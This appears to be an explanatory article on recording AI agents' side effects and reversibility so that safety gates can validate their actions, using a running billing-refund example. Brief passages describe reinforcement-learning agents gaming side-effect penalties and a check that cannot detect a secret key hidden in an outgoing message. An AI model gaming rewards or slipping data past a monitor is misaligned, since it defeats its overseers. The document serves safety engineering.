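# How AI agents can record side effects and irreversibility so that safety checks can validate their actions

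## Why a tool's reply does not tell an agent what it has changed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, issuing refunds, editing files or deleting records, and other software carries them out. After each action, the model receives a reply from the tool it used, often only a short message such as "OK" or "timeout". This message gives the status of the request but not the resulting state of the mailbox, bank account or database, or whether any change can be undone.

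Researchers and developers have begun to fill the gap with records. A tool can come with a statement of what a call may change and return a report of what the call did change. The agent can keep a running account of both, which a safety check can consult before it allows the next action.

### The tool-call loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer writes a schema for each tool that gives its name, purpose and arguments. Given these schemas and the user's request, the model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The model never runs the tools itself; the runtime, which is the software around the model, dispatches the calls and can also log, delay or refuse them. The runtime adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model then either requests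 another call or finishes. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, but the order of events is much the same.

In an invented example, a subscription business has a billing agent with three tools: one refunds a customer's charge, one emails the customer and one deletes old records. A customer, Ms Okafor, complains that she paid for months she did not use. The model requests a refund of $40 on her $120 charge, the runtime passes the request to the payment company, and the text "200 OK", the web's standard code for a successful request, appears in the conversation. Anthropic explains that the model receives only the tool's schema and the result that the developer's software returned, not the code that did the work.

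The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. Its section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), allows a result to carry text or other content, optional structured data and an error flag. It has no standard field for what the call changed, whom the change affects or whether anyone can undo it. A developer can include this information in the structured data and publish a schema for it, but the protocol does not require it. An error flag does not mean that nothing changed, because a call can fail halfway, after it has already changed something.

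### World state and agent state

The refund changes both the *world state* and the *agent state*, which follow different rules. The world state is the condition of accounts, files, databases and people outside the agent. The agent state is the information the model and its runtime hold about the task and the world, including the conversation and any records the runtime stores.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) build a theory on this split. They consider a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task, so the agent has to undo some of its work. The agent's context and beliefs (its "epistemic state") are data, so a runtime can always restore an earlier version by truncating the conversation. It can only partly roll back the world state, and how far depends on the actions the agent has already taken. Improving the agent does not remove this limit because, they write,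 even a better planner cannot unsend an email.

Suppose the billing agent emails Ms Okafor, and the runtime then cuts the conversation back to a point before the email. She still has the email, but unless the runtime kept a record outside the conversation, the agent state no longer holds any trace of it, and the model may well write to her again.

An agent's state can also show an action as complete before it has happened. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, an essay by miclchen in favour of holding agents' actions for review, gives the example of an email that waits in a review queue while the agent carries on as if it had been sent. The agent's next message may then refer to an email that the customer has never received.

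*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a call that takes effect but whose reply is lost. The model receives the same timeout as it would if the call had done nothing, although a retry is right if the call did nothing and harmful if it took effect. This is an *unknown outcome*, meaning that the runtime cannot tell whether the call took effect. Further reasoning about the timeout does not help, because the timeout does not contain that information.

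### Effects, and what it takes to undo them

An *effect* is any change that a tool call makes to the world outside the model, intended or not. The more familiar term, *side effect*, has two meanings. To a programmer, a side effect is any effect of an operation beyond the value it returns. Sending an email is a side effect in this sense even when it was the purpose of the call. Anthropic uses the term this way when it lists emails, file writes and record updates as actions with side effects.

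In AI safety, "side effect" means an unintended effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box. A programmer would call Ms Okafor's refund a side effect, but a safety researcher would not, because it was intended. If the payment company also sends her a notice that the business did not intend, both would call that a side effect.

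An effect is *reversible* when the party that acted can restore the earlier state exactly. Renaming a file is the everyday case, since whoever renamed it can usually rename it back. Even this has conditions attached. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the acting party can already write that state back without another person's help;
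- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of old file names meets only the first of these. If a customer followed a link to the old name in the meantime and got an error, renaming the file back does not undo that error.

An effect is *compensable* when a further action can reach an acceptable state, at a known cost, without restoring the old one. The idea comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a later database paper, describes compensation as undoing effects "in a semantic manner". This produces a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one that would have existed without the original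 transaction.

Whether a refund can be reversed can depend on who tries and when. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for businesses from the payment company Stripe, some card refunds can be cancelled for a short period, but only from Stripe's web dashboard and not through the programming interface that an agent would normally use. After that period, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* advises the business to create a new charge for the same amount. For an agent with access only to the programming interface, the refund is therefore compensable at best, and the compensation depends on the customer paying again. A refund also does not fully undo the original charge, because Stripe does not return the processing fee.

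An effect is *irreversible* when no available action restores or adequately compensates for what changed. Sending an email is the usual example, but writers on agents disagree about it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, class it as an action nobody can take back, because they judge actions by consequence rather than mechanism. The mailbox only gains a message, but the recipients have read it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also classes it as irreversible, but on the grounds that the runtime cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction.

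Each view fits some emails. A follow-up email can correct a wrong invoice date, but it can't undo sending one customer's bank details to another. The right label therefore depends more on the contents and circumstances of a particular call than on the tool, and any scheme of reversibility classes has to account for that. When a check has no information about the contents, treating a sent email as irreversible seems the safer default.

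Whether a call is safe to repeat is a separate matter. A call is *idempotent* when making it several times leaves the same state as making it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, as Kovalenko and Redchych note, and sending an email is not, because the second call produces a second email. Deleting a record is idempotent and may also be irreversible, so the one property is no guide to the other. (Usage varies here too: Zhai and colleagues reserve "idempotent" for actions that do not modify the world at all, such as reading a file.)

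Partial refunds are risky to retry after a timeout because Stripe allows several refunds against one charge, as long as the total does not exceed the original amount. If the billing agent repeats its $40 refund on the $120 charge, Ms Okafor may get $80.

The standard protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a write so that the service carries it out at most once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the service saves the first response for each key, including an error response, and returns it to any later request with the same key. If the later request has different arguments, the service returns an error instead. Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old and then treats a request with that key as new, so an agent that resumes a stalled job after a weekend could repeat a write it had already made.

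The *commit* is the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible to others. In Gray's (1981) database theory, a transaction either completes all its actions and commits, or aborts and leaves no effects. Gray made an exception for "real" actions, which nobody can undo. An email commits when it leaves the sender's control. Gmail's 30-second "undo send", which miclchen mentions, works because Gmail has not yet released the message. *Staging* means holding an effect back in this way so that someone can check it before it commits.

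A *gate* is a check that allows a proposed call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. A bank's requirement for a second signature on large transfers is one example. Agents' permissions often include similar checks, but as Waghmare and Sufi put it, permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

### One refund, two replies

Suppose the billing agent's refunds go through Stripe. In the first version of the story, the whole reply to the $40 refund is:

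```
200 OK
```

In the second version, the same call makes the same changes, and the reply is:

```
result:     refund accepted; not yet complete
changed:    charge 7731, amount refunded: $0 -> $40
            company's Stripe balance: reduced by $40
also sent:  refund notice, by email, to the customer
affects:    customer 2208 (Ms Okafor)
undo:       not available through this tool
            staff may be able to cancel from the dashboard, briefly
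            after that: a new $40 charge, which she would have to pay
evidence:   refund record 5519, status "pending", read back at 14:02
```

The second reply contains an *effect report*, the part of a tool's output that states what the call changed and gives evidence for it. Most of its lines affect what the agent should do next. For example, Stripe emails the customer about a refund if the charge belongs to a stored customer, the customer has an email address on file and the business has switched the notices on. The text "200 OK" is the same whether or not those conditions hold. An agent that sees only that text will probably write to Ms Okafor about her refund, even though Stripe may have already emailed her.

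The status line matters more, because an agent can easily read "OK" as "the customer has her money". A refund can be pending and later fail, for instance because she has closed her bank account. The money then goes back to the business, which can take up to 30 days, and the business has to find another way to pay her.

Stripe's programming interface returns a refund object with a status, which is more informative than "200 OK". But the developer who wraps that interface as a tool decides how much of the object reaches the model, and whether Stripe sends an email notice depends on account settings that the developer may not have considered. A fuller report can also be wrong. One that lists an undo action that does not work could do more harm than a bare "OK" if a safety check allows the call because of it.

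Ms Okafor then closes her account, and the agent proposes to delete her old records. The only record of the refund is "200 OK", so the deletion looks like routine cleanup. A safety check needs three things to judge it properly.

Before an agent deletes records, it needs to know which ones the call would remove, whether they include a person's contact details, and whether a backup exists. An *effect declaration* can provide much of this information. It is a machine-readable statement, made before any call, of what a tool can change and whether anyone can undo the change.

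A safety check needs information about what earlier calls did. In this case, a refund is still pending, and if the business has to pay it again by another route, it will need the details that the agent is about to delete. This information belongs in an *effect record*, a running account in the agent state of the effects that the agent has proposed, held back, committed or compensated for, and of those whose outcome is unknown.

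A safety check also needs a record of **what anyone can still undo**. This changes while the agent works, for example when the dashboard's cancellation period runs out, a backup expires, or a customer opens an email. An entry that was correct at 14:02 may be wrong by the evening, so the record has to include both whether an action could be undone and when that chance ends.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much such records help in practice. Formal proofs can show that no check could make a certain decision without certain information, but only within the simplified world the proof assumes. Interface specifications show what tools can declare, which may be far from what they do declare. Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Wang, for example, varies only the interface and keeps the task, the injected fault and the model fixed. Other researchers build complete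 runtime systems and score them on benchmark tasks, where it is harder to tell which part of the system produced the result. A smaller group of tests carries out the supposed undo action and compares the result with the earlier state. Surveys of deployed tools and reports of real incidents are closest to ordinary use but allow the least control. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026, though the concepts are much older and come from planning, programming languages, databases and reinforcement learning.

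## Theory: how planning, programming languages, databases and reinforcement learning represent effects

### Planning: facts, actions and the way back

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its classic notation, STRIPS, dates from the early 1970s and describes the world as a set of facts. A fact in the set is true and any other fact is false. Each action has *preconditions* (facts that must be true before it can run), an *add list* of facts it makes true and a *delete list* of facts it makes false. Running action *a* in state *s* gives a new state:

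```
a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

The new set of facts is the old set with the delete list removed and then the add list put in. For an AI agent, this set would be part of the agent state. It describes the world, but the notation does not guarantee that the description is correct.

In this notation, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) define an action *a* as reversible in a set of states *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* can run, some sequence of actions π leads back to *s* after *a* runs, so that π[a[s]] = s. If the same sequence works for every state in *S*, the action is *uniformly* reversible and the sequence is its *reverse plan*. The sequence must restore the old state exactly, so an action that is only compensable is not reversible.

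Take a tool that deletes a file *f* and another that restores it from a backup:

```
delete(f)    needs: exists(f)    adds: nothing      removes: exists(f)
restore(f)   needs: backup(f)    adds: exists(f)    removes: nothing
```

Whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it runs. If the state is {exists(f), backup(f)}, deleting the file leaves {backup(f)}, and restoring it brings back the original state, so the deletion is reversible. If the state is only {exists(f)}, the same deletion leaves the empty set, in which neither action can run, so the deletion is irreversible. A single reversibility label for "delete" would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. Real tools also behave this way. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, the version-control system, does not restore everything if a merge was pending at the time.

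A designer can sometimes make an action reversible regardless of the state in which it runs. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that a single reverse plan undoes an action in every state where the action can run exactly when some reverse plan exists such that neither the plan nor the action checks or changes any fact outside the action's preconditions. The delete tool above fails this condition because restoring the file requires backup(f), which is not a precondition of deletion. If backup(f) becomes a precondition, the tool passes. It would then refuse to run without a backup, and the label "reversible" would be correct for every call, provided that the backup is a good copy.

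Without a restriction like this, reversibility is hard to compute. Morak and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of objects, deciding whether a general action such as "delete any file" is reversible is ExpSpace-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the description. If the condition on the starting states can be any sentence of first-order logic, no algorithm can decide every case. A runtime with many tools probably can't work out reversibility from scratch, so people will need to declare at least some of it.

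The basic definition also assumes that every action has one certain outcome. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an agent airs a room by opening the window and the door. Closing the window afterwards may break it, and a broken window cannot be mended. Airing the room is therefore only *weakly* reversible, because the agent can return to the original state if all goes well. An action is *strongly* reversible if the agent is certain to get back eventually. In a second version of the example, the window breaks only in a draught, so an agent that found both closed can shut the door first and then close the window safely. An email recall that works only if the recipient has not yet opened the message is weak in this sense, and a safety check that treats it as a guaranteed undo may approve an email that cannot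 be recalled.

### What an action leaves alone, and what it sets off

A description of an action's effects must also specify what the action leaves unchanged. Deleting one file does not change the other files or the calendar, and listing every unchanged fact would be impractical. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this *frame problem* in 1969. STRIPS handles it by assuming that anything its lists do not mention stays the same. Faber and colleagues encode this assumption as a rule that carries every unmodified fact forward to the next state.

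The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of listing everything an action sets off indirectly. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, give the textbook case of a robot that moves block A off block B. The action's description must state that B is now clear, even though this follows from nothing being on top of it. They avoid the problem by banning general rules of inference and requiring each action's description to list every fact that changes, an approach they call unpalatable but standard.

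With real tools the two problems make each other worse. Under the STRIPS default, a planner treats an effect that is missing from the description as one that did not happen, and not as one it knows nothing about. If the description of the refund tool omits the payment company's email notice, for example, the computed state implies that Ms Okafor has received no email, and every later check starts from that error. Such gaps are unavoidable according to Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, who argue that practical limits leave any model of a complex setting incomplete. An effect record for real tools therefore needs a way to mark something as unknown, which plain STRIPS lacks. (It also lacks running totals, which a cumulative limit on refunds would require.)

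### The First Law of Robotics

Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their motivating cases, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that it never backed up to tape.

They propose two kinds of condition on a plan. The first, *dont-disturb*(C), forbids every step of the plan from making C false where it was true at the start. Writing W₀ for the initial description of the world and Wⱼ for the description after step *j*, the requirement is that if C holds in W₀ then it holds in every Wⱼ. The agent does not have to repair violations that were there before it began. Their rule for the disk case is:

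```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

This says that every file must either be on tape or still exist. When the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the paper, it compares the command's effects with the rule and finds a violation unless the paper is on tape. It then has four options:

- It can *disavow* the effect, if the effect was already true at the start.
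- It can *confront* a conditional effect by making sure that the condition does not hold.
- It can *evade* the violation by making another part of the rule true.
- It can *refuse* to add the action and look for another plan.

The paper exists and deletion is unconditional, so the first two options are unavailable. The planner must either archive the paper first or refuse to delete it. The comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the rule.

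A modern gate would do much the same with an effect declaration and a record of the current facts. Besides allowing or blocking the deletion, it could report that the paper is not on tape, so the agent would know what to change to make the deletion acceptable.

The second condition, *restore*(C), is weaker. It only requires C to be true again when the plan ends, and the user's goal overrides it. For example, an agent might uncompress old mail files to search them, then compress them again. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds cleanup steps. This can fail if the first phase chooses an action whose effects can't be cleaned up, even though another action would have avoided the problem. Weld and Etzioni had not met this failure in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions in software are reversible. That was a fair observation about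 files in 1994, but it seems a poor assumption for agents that send email and move money.

Their method also assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nobody else changes the world and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds for a billing agent, because its customers and colleagues act on the same accounts and a timeout leaves it unsure what its last call did.

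### Programming languages: effects attached to code

A compiler has to know what a piece of code may change before the code runs. In the MIT thesis *Types and Effects*, Lucassen (1987) proposed a class of languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect. The type describes the value the expression may return, and the effect describes its side effects, in the programmer's sense, by naming the *regions* of memory they involve. Later work on agents usually cites *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) for the idea.

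A compiler can use read and write effects to tell which expressions it may reorder or run at the same time. It can swap two expressions if neither writes to a region that the other reads or writes. The same rule applies to tool calls. Considering only the state of the charges, an agent can refund two different charges in either order, but looking up a charge gives different results before and after refunding it.

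Kovalenko and Redchych borrow the scheme directly. Each of their tools has a *footprint*, a pattern that specifies which resources the tool reads and writes. A tool that updates a calendar event has a footprint of reading and writing that one event, while a search tool's footprint is reading all events. If an argument is not yet known, a wildcard takes its place in the pattern. Software can then determine, without calling a model, that a second search was redundant or that an agent updated an event without reading it first.

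A compiler can check an effect against the program text, but a runtime usually cannot see the code behind a tool and has to rely on the tool's declaration. Kovalenko and Redchych can check their tools' declarations by replaying calls, but only because they built the simulated world in which the tools run. A region also shows where a write lands but not whether anyone can reverse it, so they had to add a separate "destructive" category.

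### Databases: sagas and compensating actions

A long database transaction that holds back all its changes until the end ties up resources and delays shorter transactions. Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas avoid this by splitting the long transaction into smaller ones, so that other users' transactions can run in between. If the smaller transactions T₁ and T₂ succeed and T₃ fails, the usual order is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, where each C compensates for the T with the same number.

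The drawback is that each small transaction commits on its own, so other people can see and use its results before the saga ends. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* deals with this by leaving the effects of dependent transactions intact. Suppose a business credits $40 to Ms Okafor's account by mistake and she spends $15 of it. Restoring yesterday's database would erase the record of her purchase, while a compensating transaction debits $40 and keeps that record.

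To do this, the system has to keep a record. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, has the system note each step as it happens, along with how to undo that step. On failure the system works back through the notes, though not always in exact reverse order. If the billing agent closed an account this way, its notes might read:

```
1  cancelled subscription     undo: reactivate on the old plan
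2  refunded $40               undo: ask the customer to pay a new $40 charge
3  deleted contact details    undo: restore from backup, until 30 June
4  emailed confirmation       undo: none
```

The order of the steps matters because step 4 has no undo. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, an entry in a software architecture reference, warns that nobody can retract a payout or an email sent before the rest of the saga is certain to complete. The compensating action may also fail, in which case a person has to step in. A step that timed out may still succeed after the system has compensated for it, and arc42 gives the example of a charge that lands after its refund. It is therefore unsafe for a saga to treat a timeout as proof that the step did not happen.

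### Reinforcement learning: reset policies and reachability

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. It starts without a list of its actions' effects, so researchers looked for ways to learn or calculate which changes it could undo. The work described here either predates tool-using language models or does not involve them, and most of its experiments took place in simulation.

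In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions. The reset policy learns a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates how well a reset would go after that action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. Before the forward policy acts, the system checks this value. If it is below a threshold, the system blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy.

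In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of "hard" resets, those that need outside intervention, by 78% without lengthening the time to solve the task. On a simulated robot that pushes a puck, the method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. But its estimates come from experience, so the reset policy can miss a dangerous state early in training, and the system detects that it is stuck only after several failed attempts to get back. Learning this way is acceptable for a robot in a simulator but not for an agent working on customers' records.

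*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalizes an agent for side effects, which in AI safety means unintended effects. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β·d(s; s′), where *s* is the current state, *s′* is a *baseline* state for comparison, *d* measures how far the two differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but will walk around a vase rather than knock it over.

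Their measure of difference is the average loss of reachable states:

```
d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )
```

Here |S| is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state *x*, and R(s; x) measures how reachable *x* is from *s*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* at all and 0 otherwise.

In the file example, suppose the agent can delete the file, restore it from a backup, make a backup or delete the backup. There are four states: file and backup, file only, backup only, and neither. The agent can reach all four from any of the first three, but from "neither" it can reach no other state. The baseline is the state in which the agent left the file alone.

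| Action | States reachable from the baseline | States reachable afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file, with a backup | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Delete the file, without a backup | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |

A second version of the measure discounts states that take longer to reach. With a discount of 0.99 per step, deleting the backed-up file scores about 0.005, because restoring it takes a step.

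Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state gives the maximum of 1 to any irreversible act, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability does better, though perhaps not by much when losses are large. With two files and no backups, there are 16 states, and the penalty is 0.75 for deleting one file and about 0.94 for deleting both. Deleting a third file would add less than 0.05. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

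### Why the baseline matters

A penalty for changing the world has to measure change against a baseline, and the obvious choices cause problems. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent is penalized for changes that it did not cause. One of the test environments of Krakovna and colleagues is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with the relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the sushi off the belt to preserve the starting state.

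Comparing with the world if the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second environment, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With the discounted penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A billing agent with this flaw would refund Ms Okafor $40, collect its reward and then charge her again, since she would have received no refund if it had done nothing.

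Their remedy compares the current state with a baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates both states forward with the agent idle. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase environments and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

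Comparing an action with doing nothing still misses some side effects. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The exact calculation also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is infeasible to compute for anything much larger than a grid world.

The choice of baseline also affects ordinary undo. Restoring a saved snapshot returns a file to its starting state, which erases any edits a colleague has made since then. Waghmare and Sufi observed this in their file tests. Compensating transactions avoid this loss by removing only one party's changes.

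*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) learns reversibility from the order of events by training a model to predict which of two observations from past runs came first. If a whole vase always comes before a broken one, something irreversible probably happened in between, whereas a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse. The agent can use the resulting score to penalize or block actions. However, a fixed order may only reflect the agent's habits. If an agent always saves a draft before renaming it, for example, renaming would look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for judging reversibility within a fixed time window, which misses longer ways to undo an action, and for applying one threshold to every kind of action.

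### What tool-using agents took from this work

A STRIPS state holds facts about the world, which a check can use to look for a way to return to an earlier state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents with a gate that searches for a sequence of calls to undo a proposed one. Effect systems attach information to the call rather than to the state, and Kovalenko and Redchych's footprints do the same for tools.

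Sagas record each completed step and how to undo it as part of the state. Kang and colleagues describe two agent systems that use a similar approach. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a stack of its completed actions so that a separate undo agent can revert them.

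The idea that reversibility is a matter of degree comes from reinforcement learning, and POLAR gives each proposed call a score between 0 and 1. The score is based on hand-written relations between tools rather than on trial and error. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if an entry for an irreversible effect is missing, the gate may approve a call it should have stopped.

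## Theory: what no safety check can decide when effects are not reported

### One timeout, two histories

Suppose the billing agent's request to refund Ms Okafor $40 times out, and the developer's tool sends no idempotency key. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so a retry may complete it or pay her twice.

Wang gives a formal definition of this situation. Take two histories *h* and *h′*, each a full account of what really happened. Γ(h) is everything the interface shows the agent after *h*, and A(h) is the set of next actions that would be safe. The interface creates *operational ambiguity* when

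```
Γ(h) = Γ(h′)    and    A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅
```

The two histories look the same through the interface, but no next action is safe after both. An agent chooses based on what it can see, so it behaves the same way after both histories and is wrong after at least one. Acting at random does not help, because an agent that resends the refund with probability *p* acts safely with probability *p* in one history and at most 1 − *p* in the other. A stronger model may better estimate which history is more likely, but as Wang points out, it cannot guarantee the right action in both.

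Whether the ambiguity remains depends on which actions count as safe. If the business accepts "pause and ask a colleague" as safe, that action belongs to both sets and the ambiguity disappears, although Ms Okafor still has to wait for her money. The definition therefore matters most for tasks that an agent has to finish by itself.

Wang describes two remedies, one for each half of the definition. An interface can give the agent enough evidence to tell the histories apart, such as a status lookup that returns "refund 5519 completed". Or it can make one action safe in both histories, even if the agent remains uncertain which one occurred. Either an idempotency key or a condition attached to every request does this. With a condition such as "refund $40 only if the amount refunded is still $0", whichever request arrives second fails harmlessly.

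### When a check sees less than the agent

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety checks. The paper's runtime, also called Cordon, holds back outward-facing actions until it can check a task as a whole. A check *M* has access to only part of a history *H*, called its projection, π_M(H). If a history that breaks the rules and one that obeys them have the same projection, *M* cannot reliably decide whether the effect should commit.

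In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. If the message includes a long string of characters, that string could be an encoded copy of the key in one history and a harmless request number in another. A check that reads only the message cannot distinguish the two histories.

The runtime dispatched the log read, so it could have recorded that the summary came from that read. With the timed-out refund, nobody on the agent's side of the interface knows whether the refund went through. A better effect record would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires the payment company's help.

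Evidence can also separate two cases partially. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, measure this with a number δ, which is 0 if a gate's evidence is the same in both cases and 1 if it always distinguishes them. When the two cases require different safe decisions, they prove that

```
α + β + δ ≥ 1
```

where α is the risk that the gate certifies an unsafe action and 1 − β is the usefulness it can promise. If δ is 0.1 and the business tolerates an α of only 1%, then β is at least 0.89, so the gate can promise to be useful no more than 11% of the time.

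The idea is decades old. In the two generals puzzle, each general will attack only if sure that the other will too, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* proves that any correct protocol must make the attack common knowledge (each general knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on), which cannot always be reached. In a close parallel from control theory, *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Miao, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that a supervisor with a partial view can enforce a specification if and only if the specification is "controllable" and "observable". Roughly, a specification is observable if it never requires conflicting decisions after event sequences that the supervisor cannot tell apart.

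### Why looking before a retry is not enough

Looking up the refund before sending it again works if the original request has already succeeded or failed and the lookup is up to date. But a request that timed out may still take effect later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that without a known limit on this delay, no strategy based on checking can both guarantee the refund and rule out a duplicate.

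The result applies to a write that is not idempotent and accepts no key. Take any strategy that is certain to complete the refund within time T of the timeout if the original request never runs. Let λ be the lag before a new refund shows up in a lookup. If the original request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent will pay twice. The proof has four steps:

1. If the original request never runs, only a second request can complete the refund, so the agent must send one within time T.
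2. If the original request is merely delayed by more than T + λ, every reply and lookup during that time is the same as if it had never run.
3. The agent therefore sends the second request in this case too.
4. The original request then takes effect, which makes two refunds.

Suppose T is 10 minutes, λ is 2 minutes and the delay is 15 minutes:

| Time | Original request never ran | Original request still in flight |
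|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 14:05 | Lookup finds no refund | Lookup finds no refund |
| 14:06 | Agent sends a second request, which refunds $40 | Agent sends a second request, which refunds $40 |
| 14:15 | Nothing happens | Original request refunds another $40 |
| Total | $40 | $80 |

Extra lookups before 14:06 would only add identical rows. An agent that waited until 14:20 would catch this delay, but it would still pay twice if the delay were half an hour.

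The lookup at 14:05 may be accurate, since no refund exists at that moment. *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial decisions with delayed outcomes, includes a tool that reads the definitive log directly. Even this tool returns "unknown" until the operation's final event has happened, because there is no outcome yet. The only option is to wait, and an order may miss its shipping deadline in the meantime.

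*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule that a gate could apply. A retry without a valid key is permissible only if the original attempt has ended and left no effect in every possible world that fits the evidence. A "not found" reply does not meet this standard, because it fits three worlds: the request never ran, it is still in flight, or it took effect and the lookup is out of date. Retrying without a valid key produces one effect in the first world and two in the others.

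The wording of an effect report therefore matters. "Not found" and "ended without effect" look similar, but only the latter justifies a retry. Liu and colleagues also separate justified retries from lucky ones. A retry after "not found" may leave the accounts correct, and a test that checks only final balances would then reward the agent for a decision that could have paid Ms Okafor twice.

### Why a reused key is enough

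According to Li's second proposition, an agent that resends a request with the same idempotency key until the service acknowledges it produces exactly one effect. This assumes that the service carries out a request at most once per key, returns the original outcome for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The effect cannot happen twice because every copy of the request, including a delayed original, carries the same key, and it happens at least once because the agent keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement.

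If both requests carry the same key, the second request at 14:06 still refunds $40. When the original arrives at 14:15, the service recognizes the key and returns the saved result without paying again. The agent doesn't need to know which request issued the refund, and it may never find out.

The assumptions can fail in several ways. A key added only to the retry does not prevent a duplicate if the original request had none. A network can also deliver one request twice and report success. The agent then sees no error that would prompt it to add a key, so only a key on the first attempt prevents a duplicate. The key must also stay the same across attempts. Li found agents that made a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, so the key could not prevent a duplicate.

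*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. This seems to require care, because the key would change if the runtime recomputed it for a retry in the next period, and two genuine refunds of the same amount to the same customer in one period would share a key. For services that do not support keys, the paper falls back on checking before a retry, which it calls best-effort protection.

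The guarantee of at least one effect can fail too. Version 1 of Stripe's interface replays saved errors, so an agent could keep resending a request without ever getting an acknowledgement of success. Version 2 is closer to Li's assumption because it tries to finish failed work when it receives a repeated request. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) warns against treating protection from repeated requests as a full recovery plan. The runtime in its experiments also records each planned call before making it and checks with the target service after a failure.

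### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

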